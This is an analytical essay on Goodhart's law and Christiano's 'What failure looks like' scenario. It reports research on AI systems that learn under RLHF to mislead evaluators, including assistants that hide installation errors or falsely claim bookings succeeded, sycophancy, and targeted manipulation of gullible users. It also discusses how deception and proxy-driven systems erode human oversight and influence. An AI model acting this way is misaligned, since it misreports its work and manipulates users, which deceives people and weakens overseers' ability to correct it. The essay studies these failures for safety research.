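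The fall in the true score rules out a purely regressional explanation, in which a higher proxy score always means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization pushes the answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and for the same reason they advised caution in extending their formulas to stronger systems. The experiment also cannot show what happens when people's own judgement is the mistaken measure, since the large model was correct by definition.

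A later theoretical paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), examines when the true score falls. It also treats the measure as the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. When very large errors are more common than very large true values (the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the law is strong, and among the highest-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. This is because a record score partly reflects real merit if huge errors are rare, but a huge error is enough to produce one if they are common.

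Under this result, the danger depends on the far end of the distribution, which people rarely see in testing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that the strong form could apply to essentially any algorithm that works in a complex environment and changes it, even one that doesn't use machine learning. This is a conjecture, since the result itself concerns a very basic model.

### When a proxy stays harmless

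Some of the conditions concern the proxy itself, such as whether its errors are thin-tailed and how closely it is related to the goal. Braganza pictures this relationship as an angle. At 0 degrees, the proxy and the goal coincide. Below 90 degrees, where he thinks most proxies fall, even people who care only about the proxy do some good. Above 90 degrees, pursuing only the proxy does net harm. As a system grows more complex, he expects the angle to drift towards 90 degrees, where pursuing only the proxy does no good. If he is right, a proxy in Christiano's scenario could stop serving its goal without anybody redesigning it.

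Other conditions limit the optimizer. A designer can stop optimizing early, as in Gao's experiments, if they know where the peak is. They can also pick an option at random, giving more weight to those that look better, instead of seeking the single best one. Thomas and Uminsky mention a proposal of this kind, called a quantilizer, and note that it reduces performance somewhat and works only if the designer knows what a safe range of ordinary actions looks like.

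Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm from optimizing an incomplete objective. The first is for the system to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, since the omitted attributes are presumably many and nobody has a list of them. The second is to let people replace the objective at regular intervals. This alone does not help against the worst possible system, which could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Regular updates do help if the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices something only to gain on its objective. In that case, each step improves the world as long as people always put the attributes they currently care about most into the objective and the system doesn't change things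 faster than they can respond. Combining regular updates with holding omitted attributes constant even leads to the best possible state.

In all of these arrangements, the human sees the full state of the world, including the omitted attributes, before choosing a new objective. The paper also stresses that the system must not hinder people from changing the objective. The repairs therefore assume that people have honest information, although the harm can occur even when they do.

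When a proxy measures people, its designer can make it harder to game. Manheim suggests keeping the metric secret, randomizing it, using several metrics at once, or choosing the metric only after the fact, but warns that secrecy reduces trust. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and contribution to the community. Several measures are harder to game than one, but someone still has to judge the quality of the work.

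People's capacity to judge AI's work may become the scarce resource. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which automating measurable work keeps getting cheaper while the cost of checking it depends on human time. As the gap widens, firms profit from deploying systems that nobody has verified, and these produce work "that satisfies measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent". Output appears enormous, but people get little benefit from it. The model gives a reason why the conditions for safely optimizing a measure could become rarer as AI improves. Better tools for checking would push the other way, and Catalini, Hui and Wu expect a good outcome if checking keeps pace.

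### Police figures and hospital waits

CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity, is the closest existing case to Christiano's example of law enforcement. Its figures influence officers' promotion and pay. According to Clarke, it initially made cities much safer. Later, officers under-reported or misreported crimes to keep the crime rate down, and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to keep their activity figures up. In New York, reported crime was down 80 percent in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent.

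If both figures were right and counted from the same starting point, then for every 100 crimes at the start there were still 60, and the police were recording only 20 of them, about a third. The evidence is thin, because Clarke took the case from a podcast and the officers gave impressions rather than counts. The 80 percent drop presumably refers to a period longer than a year, since a drop that large within a single year would be extraordinary. Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure to hit these numbers left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, partly because other successful initiatives started at the same time. But even on the officers' figure, crime fell a lot.

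Under-reporting made the crime figure false, and honest records would have ended it. They would have done little about the targeting, which could leave every figure true because the stops really happened. The targeting harmed people whose fair treatment the system did not count.

English hospitals in the 2000s showed the same mixture, in a case that Thomas and Uminsky take from a 2006 study by Bevan and Hood. The government set a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra staff for the emergency room, which did shorten the measured waits but lengthened others. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Officially, 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. Some of the 21-point gap may come from patients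 misremembering how long they waited, rather than from false reporting.

### Sorting the four institutions

The table pairs each of the four institutional examples in *What failure looks like* with a version of the failure in which everyone tells the truth. The last column was constructed for comparison and is not from the post.

| Institution | What it pursues | How it fails in Christiano's account | How it could fail with no deception |
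|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit | They manipulate consumers, capture regulators, extort and steal | They cut whatever buyers do not pay for, such as clean air for the neighbours |
| Investors | A sense of having had an impact | Advisers manipulate them into believing they have had one | Advisers report truthfully how much money went out, and nobody studies what it achieved |
| Police | Fewer complaints, a greater reported sense of security | They hide failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens | They concentrate on offences that people report and neglect the rest |
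| Legislation | The appearance of solving problems | It undermines people's ability to perceive problems and supplies convincing narratives | Legislators pick problems with quick, visible results and leave slow ones alone |

The profit example is the closest to simple neglect of the goal. A company that extorts money or captures a regulator really does make the profit it reports, but that profit no longer measures value to customers. Manipulating consumers is a mixed case, because someone has deceived them but the sales figures are correct. In the police example the measure itself becomes false, as it did under CompStat. In the investor and legislation examples, people come to hold false beliefs.

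Christiano's endings rely heavily on deception, though the right-hand column suggests that they don't have to. Neglect may also come before deception. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains why he expects AI systems not to tamper with their sensors until quite late. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve stages that show hints of corruption, and a weaker AI could spot these and give a low score. Neglect doesn't leave that kind of trace, because every reading is true, so someone would have to notice what isn't being measured.

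Deception stops people from noticing that a measure has separated from its goal. A city with a working press can discover a neglected problem and change the target, much as the human does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But if the legislature has learned to score well by making citizens less aware of their problems, the city loses both the goal and the means to correct the target. This is easiest when the score is somebody's impression, because misleading that person is enough to raise it.

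## When the measure is human approval

Many institutions use people's judgement as a proxy. Political parties count votes, shops count sales, police departments count complaints, and chatbot companies count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An optimizer can improve its score by changing what the people who give it see, believe or feel, because they are part of the world it acts on.

Manipulation can therefore appear without anybody intending it. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings may want only a better product, but if misleading replies sometimes earn higher ratings than honest ones, training will strengthen whatever habits produced the misleading replies, even if nobody at the company knows.

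The two readings of the whimper scenario are also harder to separate when the measure is human approval. A system that pursues approval can raise its score by changing what people believe, so optimizing the proxy and corrupting communication can be the same process.

### Telling the judge what the judge believes

The Cold Takes blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes a hypothetical in which the blogger trains an AI system by rating its answers. One question is about relations between men and women before agriculture. The blogger has already published an essay on this, and in the hypothetical the essay is wrong. When the system answers correctly, the blogger feels defensive and marks the answer as bad, then marks the next attempt as good because it agrees with the essay.

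A system trained on ratings like these could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to predict what the judge will accept and say that. If the judge is right about 95 questions in 100, an honest system gets 95 good ratings and a system that says what the judge will accept gets 100. The judge can't tell the two systems apart on those 95 questions, which is the difficulty Christiano raised with Ngo.

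This argument assumes that the system can model its judge well and that developers take no countermeasures. A weaker system might learn only a cruder habit, such as agreeing with whatever the person seems to think. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it would earn much of the same extra approval.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Even an evaluator with no mistaken opinions can misjudge a system if they see only part of what it did. A ChatGPT user, for instance, rates an answer without seeing the web pages the system consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a system against a reward model that learned from people's choices between outputs.

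Let G be the true value of a course of events, and V the value that the evaluator expects after seeing only the visible part. The evaluator prefers one course of events to another with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂))),

where a larger β means fewer random slips. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements about G. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers V instead (up to a constant), so it trains the system to look good.

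Lang and colleagues say that people overestimate a system when V is higher than G and underestimate it when V is lower. They define two failures by comparing the trained system with the one that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, the trained system looks better than the best system, and people overestimate it more. In overjustification, people underestimate the trained system less than the best one, but the trained system actually performs worse.

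Their main theorem covers settings where the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If RLHF settles on a system that looks best but isn't, that system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best system. This follows because a system's average apparent value equals its average true value, plus the average overestimation, minus the average underestimation. The system that RLHF chose has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so people must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

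Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time and success is worth 6 points. A failure is worth −4 points if the log shows the error and −5 if the assistant hides it, because a hidden fault is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. On average, trying is then worth 1 point if the assistant leaves errors visible and half a point if it hides them.

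However, the evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried, so it values an empty log at −1. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 2.5 points on average, compared with 1 for trying openly, so training favours hiding. Training would favour trying openly only if the evaluator thought an empty log had more than an 80 percent chance of hiding a failure.

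Overjustification arises when the evaluator can't see good work. Suppose another installation succeeds nine times in ten, and the log is silent when it does. The assistant can also produce a detailed log, which annoys the reader and subtracts one point whenever the installation works. A success is again worth 6 and a visible failure −4. The table shows how an evaluator would rate the options if they took a silent log to mean a 50 or 90 percent chance that the installation worked.

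| Option | True average value | Apparent value at 50 percent trust | Apparent value at 90 percent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Install with a detailed log | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

If the evaluator is doubtful, the agent learns to install with a detailed log, which is overjustification. If the evaluator is trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation, which is deceptive inflation. Training never favors the quiet installation, at any level of trust, because skipping leaves the same silent log and never produces an error message. Lang and colleagues found a similar switch from detailed logging to skipping in their own small simulations.

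One fix is to tell the training process what the evaluator can and cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. The fix requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and even then some information is missing. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's opinion of suppression can't be inferred from ratings of successful installations. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators question the system, or mixing easy partial checks with some complete ones that take more effort.

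The theorem describes the end point of training with unlimited data, and real systems may stop well short of it. It also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the system behaves. An evaluator who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, just as people who know that their police hide complaints can discount the complaint figures. In Christiano's scenario, evaluators would find it hard to keep this knowledge up to date because the systems keep changing through trial and error.

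This theory doesn't cover persuasion, because it assumes that the evaluator's habits of judgement are fixed and that the system can't tell the evaluator what happened. It therefore explains concealment better than it explains changes to the evaluator.

### Evaluators under time pressure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would teach models to mislead real people when nobody intended it. They used two small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs.

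The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other learned from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. There was not enough human data for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They did this after a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

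Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each reading question. For each programming question, they had ten minutes and could run the program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
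|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained on judgements of similar answers, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

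The evaluators' comments give some idea of how this happened. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to read, which pushed evaluators towards testing, and its wrong programs often passed their tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's program.

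To check that the imperfect reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

This is the strongest experimental evidence that standard training can teach a model to mislead people as a side effect, because real people made the errors and nobody asked the model to deceive them. It is narrower evidence of manipulation that exploits people's psychology, because the programming model mostly learned to pass simple tests. The three-minute time limit also matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), so most readers could only have skimmed them. Wen and colleagues did not test whether evaluators with more time or more skill would have resisted being misled.

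Voters and customers rarely have more than three minutes to judge a claim, though, and nobody pays them for being right. In these respects, the experiment may offer better conditions for human judgement than ordinary life does.

### Finding the users who can be gamed

Unlike external evaluators, who usually tell a system nothing about themselves, users describe their lives and problems in the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how training can lead a system to use this information.

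The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they retrained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The situations included therapy-like conversations, help with booking travel, advice about a risky action, and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

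- In the booking task, a tool for making the reservation returned an error that the user could not see. Reporting the error tended to earn bad ratings. The model came to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea in the first place.
- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.
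- With users who were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. The simulation gave these users a good experience afterwards, which raised their later ratings.

The advice task comes closest to changing the person in order to raise the score. In the other tasks the model exploits a weakness or blind spot the user already has, but here its advice changes what the user does, which leads the user to give better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the setup is unrealistic.

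The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that they rewarded good advice. When only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model still learned to give it to those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' descriptions contained hints, for example that a person was gullible and relied heavily on the chatbot, but the results were similar when the descriptions did not directly state that the person was gullible. A developer who looked at average behaviour would have seen very little wrong. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent of such users scored no differently from the original.

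The researchers tried two repairs:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training. Even when this made up as much as three-quarters of the data, it hardly reduced the harm in the therapy task, although it did improve the safety scores.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped claiming success and instead talked users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

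Because the users were simulated and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harm, the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show that being rare does little to protect such people when the system can recognize them. Society-wide manipulation might then consist of many private distortions, each fitted to its audience, with no common message that journalists or opponents could rebut. This is an extrapolation from small models in short conversations. With conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns.

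### Sales, votes and attention

People other than developers also optimize for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

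For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for harmful content.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent means that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally, so a gain of 5.93 means the trained model won 55.93 percent of the contests.

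| Setting and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm checked | Messages with this harm before | Messages with this harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
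| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased while the posts became more popular.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The relative increase was large, but disinformation remained uncommon. The distortions could also be small. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80.

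To see whether the results depended on the audience, El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, income and education. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3 and 18.0 percent on average relative to the untrained models. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competing for approval therefore seems to cause harm in some settings, but which harm depends heavily on who is judging.

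People shown pairs of pitches from the untrained and trained Llama models preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, so its appeal to simulated customers carried over to real ones. But training increased the share of pitches that misrepresented the product by only about 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a preference 6 points above an even split. As in the persuasion trials, the false claims look mostly like a by-product. A simulated customer who never sees the product description can't penalize the model for inventing a silicone case.

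Real audiences can check some claims, with help from competitors, journalists and courts. El and Zou simulated none of that help, and they expect that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalize fabrication and so reduce the problem. Their experiment shows which way competition for a poorly informed audience can push a system, but not how far it would push one in a market or an election.

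When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Disempowering conversations in ordinary use

Tests with simulated users don't show how often real users reward this kind of behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. All of them came from Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic, where several of the researchers work.

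They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant could convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really agree, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

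Transcripts rarely show what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly lenient standard with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type was severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5 percent for society and culture and 5 percent for health. In software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the rate was below 1 percent.

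Sharma and colleagues found signs that harm had happened in some conversations, with distorted belief in 0.048 percent and regretted or misaligned action in 0.018 percent. That would be about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages Claude had written, then said the words were not their own. Others cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of conspiracies the assistant had confirmed. These figures are probably too low, since people who later regret something may never return to the conversation to say so.

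In the conversations that distorted reality, the user usually offered a suspicion and asked whether it was right, the assistant agreed emphatically, and the user built further on the answer. The assistant rarely invented things outright. Most of these conversations escalated. This pattern fits training for approval better than a plan to mislead, because the user is asking for the harmful reply. The request also makes it harder to call the exchange manipulation. Someone who asks for agreement and gets it has not been tricked in any ordinary sense, although the agreement still exploits a weakness in their reasoning.

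Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline for all three types. The researchers also tested a preference model, or reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher.

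This supports the central assumption of Williams and colleagues that some real users reward behaviour that may harm them. It doesn't show that ratings caused the behaviour, because the transcripts come from finished products and don't reveal what in training led to a given reply. Users who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. The share of disempowering conversations in the feedback data rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models, the users or the kind of people who gave feedback had changed.

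The data are equally limited as evidence about society. They cover one company's service, with no comparison group to show what the same people would have believed without it. Most of the high-risk conversations concern partners, relatives and careers, so the typical harm is private. The 5 percent rate for society and culture is more relevant to politics, but it doesn't show that distorted conversations about public affairs lead to distorted public decisions.

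### The GPT-4o update and its reversal

Developers have so far noticed and reversed some of these failures. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

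OpenAI's own account, published that May, closely matches the theory. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each beneficial when assessed alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of its pre-release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

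This case is evidence against a simple version of the whimper story. OpenAI withdrew an update within days, even though it had scored well on the company's own measures. The evidence that made the difference came from outside those measures, when users publicly posted the model's replies and other people could see that they were absurd. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release.

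The correction was quick partly because the fault was obvious. The update changed the model's behaviour for a great many users at once, and the flattery looked ridiculous to people who were not receiving it. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice the fault in a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which misbehaved with 2 percent of users.

The Cold Takes blogger worries that after such a correction, training will go on rewarding whatever manipulation developers fail to detect. The booking experiment is a small example, because filtering out the false confirmations left the model with a subtler way to avoid a bad rating. But this was only one task with one filter, and the same kind of filter reduced harm in other tasks. Whether people can keep making such repairs as systems grow more complicated is a separate question.

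Public complaint also depends on users recognizing that something went wrong. In the Claude conversations with signs of distorted belief, most users expressed continued belief rather than regret. A company that waited for complaints would have heard little from these users and might have received some thumbs-ups.

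## How human reasoning loses influence

When an AI assistant talks someone further into a false suspicion, that person is reasoning worse, at least for a while. But human reasoning can also lose influence without getting worse, much as a chess player drops in a club's rankings when stronger players join. People who say AI is "eroding" human reasoning may mean either, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

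Relative loss means that human reasoning steers a shrinking share of what happens, even if people reason as well as before. This would happen if a parliament debated as well as ever while most of the economy followed decisions that no member had looked at. Absolute loss means that people become worse at reasoning, or lose skills and information they once had. If schoolchildren stopped learning arithmetic, that would be an absolute loss even if no machine ever made a decision for them.

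### Which loss Christiano meant

In *What failure looks like*, human reasoning grows weaker only relative to automated reasoning, as the word "compared" indicates. Christiano's exchange with Ngo largely confirms this reading. Ngo had argued that powerful AI should improve humanity's ability to steer its own course in many ways. His example was Google search, which gives people much better access to information than they had before, even though its owner optimizes it mainly for things it can measure.

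Christiano said he didn't disagree with this at all. He argued that human steering is currently "basically the only game in town", but that AI will add non-human reasoning that can also steer the future, and human reasoning will then lose relative influence. He thought people could still benefit enormously, as long as the automated reasoners benefited too. Whether the harms outweigh the benefits was a separate question and mostly irrelevant to his claim, which was about relative influence over the very long term.

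So rising incomes and better information are not evidence against Christiano. But a falling share of influence is not bad in itself. I can hand my investments to a fund manager and be happy with the result for decades. Christiano also needs the premise that automated reasoning will steer the future somewhere people don't want to go, and he states it. He says that once human reasoning is no longer the only kind steering the future, events are more likely to go in ways a human wouldn't choose, and people are more likely to dislike those.

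He also has a fairly demanding idea of steering. Ngo asked whether Facebook's news feed steers the future towards political polarization. Christiano thought it didn't in any meaningful sense, or only as a toaster steers the world towards more toast, because nothing in the feed picks actions for their long-term effect on polarization. Ordinary A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions on different users and keeps the one that scores better, came much closer in his view. If a company ran such tests on more users and over longer periods, it would steer the world towards whatever it was selecting for.

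### A growth-rate illustration

Human judgement could lose relative influence with no absolute loss, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that human judgement steers 95 percent of a society's resources, which grow by 3 percent a year, and systems pursuing proxies steer the other 5 percent, which grow by 10 percent a year. No resources move between the two groups.

| Year | Steered by human judgement | Steered by proxies | Human share |
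|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 25 | 199 | 54 | 79% |
| 50 | 416 | 587 | 42% |
| 75 | 872 | 6,359 | 12% |
| 100 | 1,826 | 68,903 | 2.6% |

The two groups control equal amounts after about 45 years. By the end of the century, people control 19 times as much as they did at the start, but less than 3 percent of the total. In the calculation, this happens without anyone deceiving them or their thinking getting worse.

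The result depends much more on the gap between the growth rates than on the starting shares. If proxies began with only 1 percent of resources, the groups would still become equal after about 70 years. But if proxy-driven resources grew by 4 percent instead of 10, people would still steer about 88 percent of resources after a century.

In the example's later rows, the economy is almost entirely proxy-driven and grows by 10 percent a year, far faster than any real economy has grown for so long. Those rows make sense only if AI speeds up growth a great deal. Christiano thinks that quite likely, but many people don't. The example also ignores the possibility that people take resources back. If they moved about 6.5 percent of the proxy-driven resources under human judgement each year, their share would never fall. A tax on the faster-growing group would do roughly this, if people could still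 impose one.

### Why measurable goals might win resources

Christiano expects a gap of this sort because of selection. Firms, governments and individuals pursue a mix of goals, some of them easy to measure. Measurable goals are easier to pursue, so those who concentrate on them do better and come to control a growing fraction of resources. People and organizations also get better at pursuing their own measurable goals and focus on them more. He assumes only that AI makes measurable goals easier to pursue relative to the rest, not that competition becomes fiercer.

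Ngo thought this was true only where success depends on people who look at metrics. Where it depends on reality, he expected a bad metric to be punishing:

- A company that trains its employees to hold beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways will lose to one whose employees think usefully.
- A company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximizes sustainable revenue growth.
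- Chasing short-term customer retention costs a company its customers in the long term.

He was more worried about organizations that depend on politicians' favour, if the politicians look only at simple metrics. But he doubted that politicians feel much pressure to do so, given how readily they ignore economists' advice on raising GDP.

Christiano replied that earning more money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are also easily measured goals. Firms benefit because these goals extend smoothly from the short-term figures they already track. He added that non-profits often use metrics to guide their decisions too, and seem better at the things a metric captures, such as finding donors.

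This is a good answer to Ngo's examples, since a company with sustainable revenue is still pursuing revenue. But if pursuing crude metrics backfires, selection should favour organizations that plan far ahead, keep their customers and employ people who think well. These organizations would do less damage than those that pursue quarterly results. They would still have no reason to protect anything that never affects their revenue or survival, and on the proxy reading that neglect is enough for the scenario to occur.

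Ngo had other doubts about how strong the pressure is. The biggest technology companies have hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, so they don't need to optimize every metric. He also thought that innovation and exploration drive the economy more than optimization does, and innovation is hard to measure. And he saw no reason to expect millions of systems with simple goals to push in one direction, since their effects might mostly cancel out.

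Proxy-driven resources can be lost to human judgement without sharing an aim, and in the table 97 percent of the total could belong to a thousand rivals. But if the rivals cancelled each other out, people who agreed among themselves might get their way with a small share, as a small party sometimes does in a divided parliament. Neither man gave figures for how much faster measurable goals grow. In Braganza's simulation, competition moved practice towards the proxy, but the shift could stop well short of the extreme, so the argument supports a shift towards proxies better than it supports a growth gap of seven points a year.

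### Machines and muscles

Engines now do far more physical work than human bodies, a relative loss for humans that few people would call a catastrophe. Ngo remarked that if someone had written a similar post a few centuries ago about machines overtaking human physical power, he would have made the same complaint, that it gave no reason to think the harm would outweigh the gains.

Christiano answered that he sees no plausible way for humans to use physical power for some long-term goals but not others; a tractor, for example, pulls whatever the farmer hitches to it. Automated reasoning, however, might serve some long-term goals much more readily than others, in particular those that arise naturally from training objectives and those that training most easily finds in a neural network.

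The comparison therefore depends on whether AI is neutral between aims. Engines were not perfectly neutral, since they did more for mine owners than for handloom weavers. But a person always decided what the engine was for, and other people could argue with that person, tax him or vote against him. If AI became equally good at pursuing whatever people asked for, including things they can't measure, Ngo's comparison would hold, and automated reasoning would be one more tool. This is the same disagreement as in their discussion of training, about whether systems trained on measurable tasks will also learn to pursue goals that nobody can measure.

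Another difference is that when machines took over much physical labour, people still had their intellectual skills. Ngo himself pointed out, when discussing inequality, that these skills ended up more valuable, whereas horses lost nearly all their economic value. He expects social skills to hold their value after AI, because people care about dealing with other humans for its own sake. That might protect incomes, but it is less clear that it would protect people's influence over decisions that no longer involve them.

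### Learning with an assistant at hand

Absolute loss is easier to study, because researchers can take the assistant away and see what people can do alone. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues that became a journal article in 2025, describes the best-known field experiment. Nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics in sessions covering about 15 percent of their course. Some used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used a tutor version with instructions designed to protect their learning. The plain version raised practice performance by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. When the researchers removed access, students who had used the plain version did 17 percent worse than students who had never had AI help. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm.

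Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller trial with 52 software developers, most of whom had been programming for at least four years. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The "17 percent" in most summaries is therefore a difference in percentage points. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it.

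Shen and Tamkin also watched every screen recording and sorted the assisted developers into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were between 24 and 39 percent in three patterns, and between 65 and 86 percent in the other three, where people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts. The highest average came from developers who let the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it. But there were only 26 assisted developers, so each pattern describes a handful of people, and the more curious developers may have chosen the higher-scoring patterns.

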